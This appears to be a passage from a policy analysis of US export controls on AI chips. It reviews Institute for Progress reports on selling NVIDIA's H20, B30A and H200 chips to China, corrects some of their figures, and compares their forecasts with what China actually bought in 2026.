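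A broader replacement took longer. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported in February that a rule had gone to the White House for review. The Diffusion Framework formally ended on November 19 under a differently titled rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also required licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Burga's list included all five except Brazil, an omission that illustrates how hard it is to guess where smugglers will go next.

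The same rule restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that a location check can't detect. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) says that BIS removed several of the old framework's licence exceptions but kept the one for chip manufacturing, so the LPP exception appears to be gone.

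Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need the new five-country licences if the exporter meets reporting requirements. That exemption depends on who owns the buyer, not on how secure the chip is. No US rule in force in 2025 or 2026 appears to have made access to chips depend on security features built into them. BIS doesn't publish individual licences, so some may include such a condition.

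BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 2027 and could still add an exemption for certified chips. But the stricter rule is already in place, so an exemption would loosen it. If the certified chips then proved easy to crack, controls would be weaker than they are today, and Burga's assurance about the worst case would no longer apply.

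## Which chips to sell to China: the H20, B30A and H200 reports

Burga left China out of his proposal for conditional controls, but the US government still had to decide which chips American companies could sell there. In 2025 it faced that decision over three NVIDIA chips, and Burga co-wrote an IFP report on each. *The H20 Problem* came out in April. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan, Burga and Fist, 2025) assessed the B30A in October, and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga, Fist and Adamson, 2025) covered the H200 in December.

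The H100, H200 and H20 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B300 and B30A belong to the next generation, Blackwell. The H20 and B30A are weaker versions that NVIDIA designed for China.

### The H20 and the supercomputer rule

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, which keeps it under the US limits on chip speed but makes it a poor chip for training. Inference usually depends more on how quickly a chip can read a model from its memory, which the H20 does well. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress cited an analysts' estimate that the H20 is about 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference.

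When officials wrote the limits, companies used inference mainly to serve customers. Burga and his co-authors pointed out that by 2025 developers also used it to build better models. A model can generate data for training the next one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training rewards the successful attempts. Venkat Somala had made a similar argument a month earlier in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*.

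In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht argued for allowing the sales. Leicht wrote that a country that can buy only H20s still lacks the chips to build a competitive frontier model. Earlier US policy had aimed to stop China from building such models rather than to hold back its general progress, and Leicht argued that banning inference chips would signal a much broader aim. The line between building and running models was already fading by then, but the H20 was still slow at the initial training that reinforcement learning builds on.

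The immediate concern in April was a $16 billion order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. At about $12,000 a chip, that is 1.33 million H20s. Together they would have about as much processing power as 200,000 H100s, roughly matching Colossus, xAI's data centre of 200,000 chips. The report's figure of more than six times the size of Colossus is based only on the number of chips.

Burga and his co-authors argued that the sale was probably illegal already. An existing rule barred exporters from sending H20s to China for use in a supercomputer. BIS defines that as a system with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision (32-bit) computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 1,000 teraflops, or a thousand trillion calculations a second. The report takes the H20's speed as 74 teraflops:

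200,000 teraflops ÷ 74 teraflops per chip ≈ 2,700 chips

1,330,000 chips ÷ 2,700 chips per cluster ≈ 490 clusters

The three companies would have had to spread the chips over about 490 separate clusters to stay legal. The authors thought this very unlikely, since large clusters train models more efficiently.

However, 74 teraflops is the H20's speed in TF32, an NVIDIA format that rounds numbers more coarsely than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In FP32, the usual meaning of single precision, the chip reaches 44 teraflops. At that speed, the legal limit rises to about 4,500 chips, and the order would fill about 290 clusters. Three companies would still be unlikely to build 290 small clusters when they could build a few large ones. The larger cluster would also still count as a supercomputer. The authors estimated that 2,700 chips would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, and by the same method 4,500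 would need about 25,000.

The correction weakens the other evidence more. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, although the instructions cover only fine-tuning, the adjustments made after the main training. Training the model on 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, depending on how efficiently Tencent used them, and the authors thought nine was more realistic. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its similar-sized V3 model in less than two months. The authors concluded that Tencent had probably used a larger, illegal cluster. But with 4,500 chips, training would take about two to five months, so Tencent could more plausibly have stayed within the limit.

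The report recommended that BIS stop the shipments and then close the gap permanently. BIS could close it by controlling any data-centre chip packaged with the advanced memory that it already restricted as a separate part, or by adding memory speed to the measures in its rules.

Shortly after publication, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had imposed a licence requirement on H20 exports to China because of the supercomputer rule. The requirement was close to what the report had recommended, but it came too soon for the report to be a likely cause. The policy lasted about four months. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) describes how the administration allowed H20 sales in August and the Chinese government then banned its companies from buying NVIDIA products in September.

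### The B30A and the compute advantage

By October the question was whether to sell China a much better chip, the B30A. According to press reports, it would have half the performance of NVIDIA's flagship B300 at about half the price, and more than 12 times the H20's processing power. A buyer could link two B30As in place of each B300. Adamson and colleagues estimated that a training cluster built this way would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same performance. Networking would cost twice as much and servers about 10% more, while energy would cost less.

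A limit on the speed of each chip therefore does little if a country can buy as many as it wants. Adamson and colleagues looked instead at the total, using a ratio they called the compute advantage:

compute advantage = AI computing power the US obtains in a year ÷ AI computing power China obtains in that year

They expected American companies to produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s in 2026. Without sales to China, US buyers would get three-quarters of these, or about 5.17 million, and buyers in partner countries would get the rest. Chinese chipmakers would produce the equivalent of 167,000 B300s. Dividing 5.17 million by 167,000 gives the US a 31-to-1 advantage.

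The Institute for Progress team then calculated how the ratio would change if China also obtained American chips. American buyers would get just as many chips if chipmakers could expand production to meet Chinese orders (elastic supply), but if they couldn't (inelastic supply), sales to China would leave fewer for everyone else.

| American chips going to China in 2026 | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
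|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned US output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative sales: 26% of NVIDIA's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline sales: 45% of NVIDIA's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales: 45% of all US companies' planned output | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The summary exaggerates the effect of legal sales by comparing an advantage of less than 4 times with one of 31 times, which was calculated as if nobody smuggled chips. If the baseline includes the authors' own smuggling estimate, conservative sales would cut the advantage by a factor of about three, not eight. The smuggling estimate may be too high, because it comes to about a million H100-equivalents in one year, while Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 for all the years through 2025.

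The results depend most on Chinese demand. The 26% demand assumption is China's share of NVIDIA's revenue before the 2022 controls, and the 45% assumption is based on how heavily Chinese companies stockpiled foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. Both are reasonable analogies, not forecasts of actual orders. Huawei's output matters much less once sales begin. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as expected, the advantage without exports would halve from 31 to about 15, but with conservative sales it would fall only from 4.0 to 3.5. Elasticity makes little difference until China buys a large part of American output.

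The ratio also covers only one year's new chips. When the report came out, the US had about five times China's existing AI supercomputing capacity. More chips do not guarantee better AI, either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms to weaker hardware and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies policing it.

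### The H200 and two ways of counting

President Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales in November 2025, and the administration turned to the H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 has almost six times the H20's processing power and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, nine times the maximum under US export thresholds. It also outperformed anything made in China. Khan and colleagues calculated that it had 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, and 50% more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory.

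NVIDIA advertised Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. If that were generally true, selling H200s would do little to help China catch up, but Khan and colleagues reduced the advantage to only 1.7 times. They divided the 30 by two because NVIDIA had compared the chips using different number formats, by 3.5 because it had assumed poor networking for the H200, and by 2.5 because Blackwell chips cost more. The networking correction favors the H200 because it assumes large H200 networks that NVIDIA no longer seems to sell. Industry experts told the team that without those networks, Blackwell would typically be 2.5 to 5 times more cost-effective for large models. For training, an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, and Khan and colleagues expected the Chinese government to cover part of that.

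The compute advantage now also depended on number formats. FP8 stores each number in eight bits and FP4 in four, so FP4 is faster but less precise. Blackwell chips can calculate in either format, while Hopper and Huawei chips can't use fewer than eight bits. A B300 is three times faster in FP4 than in FP8, but in December 2025 no leading developer was known to use that extra speed to train large models.

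Khan and colleagues therefore did each calculation for both FP8 and FP4. With no exports or smuggling, the US would obtain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if developers used FP8, and 49 times as much if they made full use of FP4. The FP4 figure is higher because about 70% of American chip output could run four-bit calculations.

For unrestricted H200 sales, the Institute for Progress team calculated a US advantage of 1.3 to 4.0 with FP8, or 2.1 to 6.7 with FP4, depending on Chinese demand and elasticity. One sentence in the report links the lower range to FP4, apparently by mistake, and the summary gives the lowest value as 1.2. These results are somewhat better for the United States than those for the B30A, partly because China would get less computing power for the same money. China's very large deficit would still shrink most of the way to a fairly small one.

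### The case for selling

Supporters of sales also worry about losing the lead. Chinese developers who use NVIDIA chips write their software for NVIDIA's systems. If they can't buy those chips, they have to use Huawei's, report the faults and help fix them, which gives Huawei customers, revenue and practice. Huawei could then compete with NVIDIA abroad. Sales to China would instead help pay for NVIDIA's next designs. ITIF argued that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted", because Beijing would rather its companies bought domestic chips, even if they are worse. The H200 was also a generation old, so American companies would keep the best chips.

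Jensen Huang made a similar argument in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Adamson and colleagues replied that Huawei's problem was manufacturing, not a lack of customers. Export controls on chipmaking equipment had left China with far less capacity to produce advanced chips than the United States and its partners. Analysts estimated that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips were usable, compared with probably 60% to 80% of NVIDIA's Blackwells. China also made almost none of the advanced memory that AI chips need. In every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart, investigators had found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, stockpiled before the rules tightened.

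If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, NVIDIA's sales add to China's total chip supply and take little business from Huawei. The authors also expected Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington did. They thought the US could hold Huawei back more effectively by blocking remaining sales of the lithography machines used to make advanced chips and policing memory exports more strictly.

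This is a good answer for the next year or two. It is weaker on software, where the benefits to Huawei could outlast its production problems. Khan and colleagues accepted that a complete ban could push China's best developers towards Huawei, but said that Beijing was already pushing them that way and that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run as a result.

How much extra revenue NVIDIA would earn from selling chips to China depends on whether it can increase production. *The H20 Problem* described NVIDIA as able to sell every chip it made, in which case Chinese orders would add little revenue and leave American customers with fewer chips. If NVIDIA could make more chips, the sales would add much more revenue and American buyers would lose nothing, but China would still gain computing power.

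*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposed a compromise in which the United States would stop trying to keep China one generation of chips behind and instead protect its lead in total computing power. The rules would be based on something like the compute advantage, and officials could allow some sales as long as they limited the quantity.

### What China bought in 2026

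On December 8, 2025, the day after the H200 report came out, Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell high-end chips to China if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies noted in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) that Beijing was reportedly already planning to limit purchases.

That is largely what happened. BIS eased its licensing policy in January, and Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held up the imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

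By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 44,000 to 60,000 H200s. Kress also said NVIDIA had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason, and that its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales.

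These quantities are far below those in the IFP scenarios. If each of the ten approved companies had received 10,000 H200s, the American advantage would fall only from 11.7 to about 11 under the October report's other assumptions, including smuggling. Adding the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would lower it to about 8, still twice the advantage in the conservative sales scenario.

The authors were right that Beijing would protect Huawei's market, but they underestimated how far it would go. In October 2025 they expected import restrictions to be brief or narrow, because Huawei couldn't meet demand. In December they noted that China had not restricted the H200, and they expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of them. Beijing instead accepted a shortage of computing power for much of 2026.

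The other side didn't get what it hoped for either. Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing wouldn't let Chinese companies buy enough of the chips to draw many customers away from Huawei. NVIDIA had substantial sales in only one quarter, with no clear prospect of more.

The October report forecast that Huawei's 2026 production would be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 1% to 2% of American output. That can't be checked yet, since 2026 isn't over. David Feith repeats the percentage in a 2026 paper for the Hudson Institute, but he takes it from IFP, so it isn't independent confirmation. James reported in August that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market, but Huawei and its Chinese rivals could do that without making many chips if Beijing kept most foreign ones out.

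The evidence about quality is better. Huawei had said it wouldn't match the H200 until late 2027. Feith wrote that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months and was still behind the H100, which NVIDIA released in 2022.
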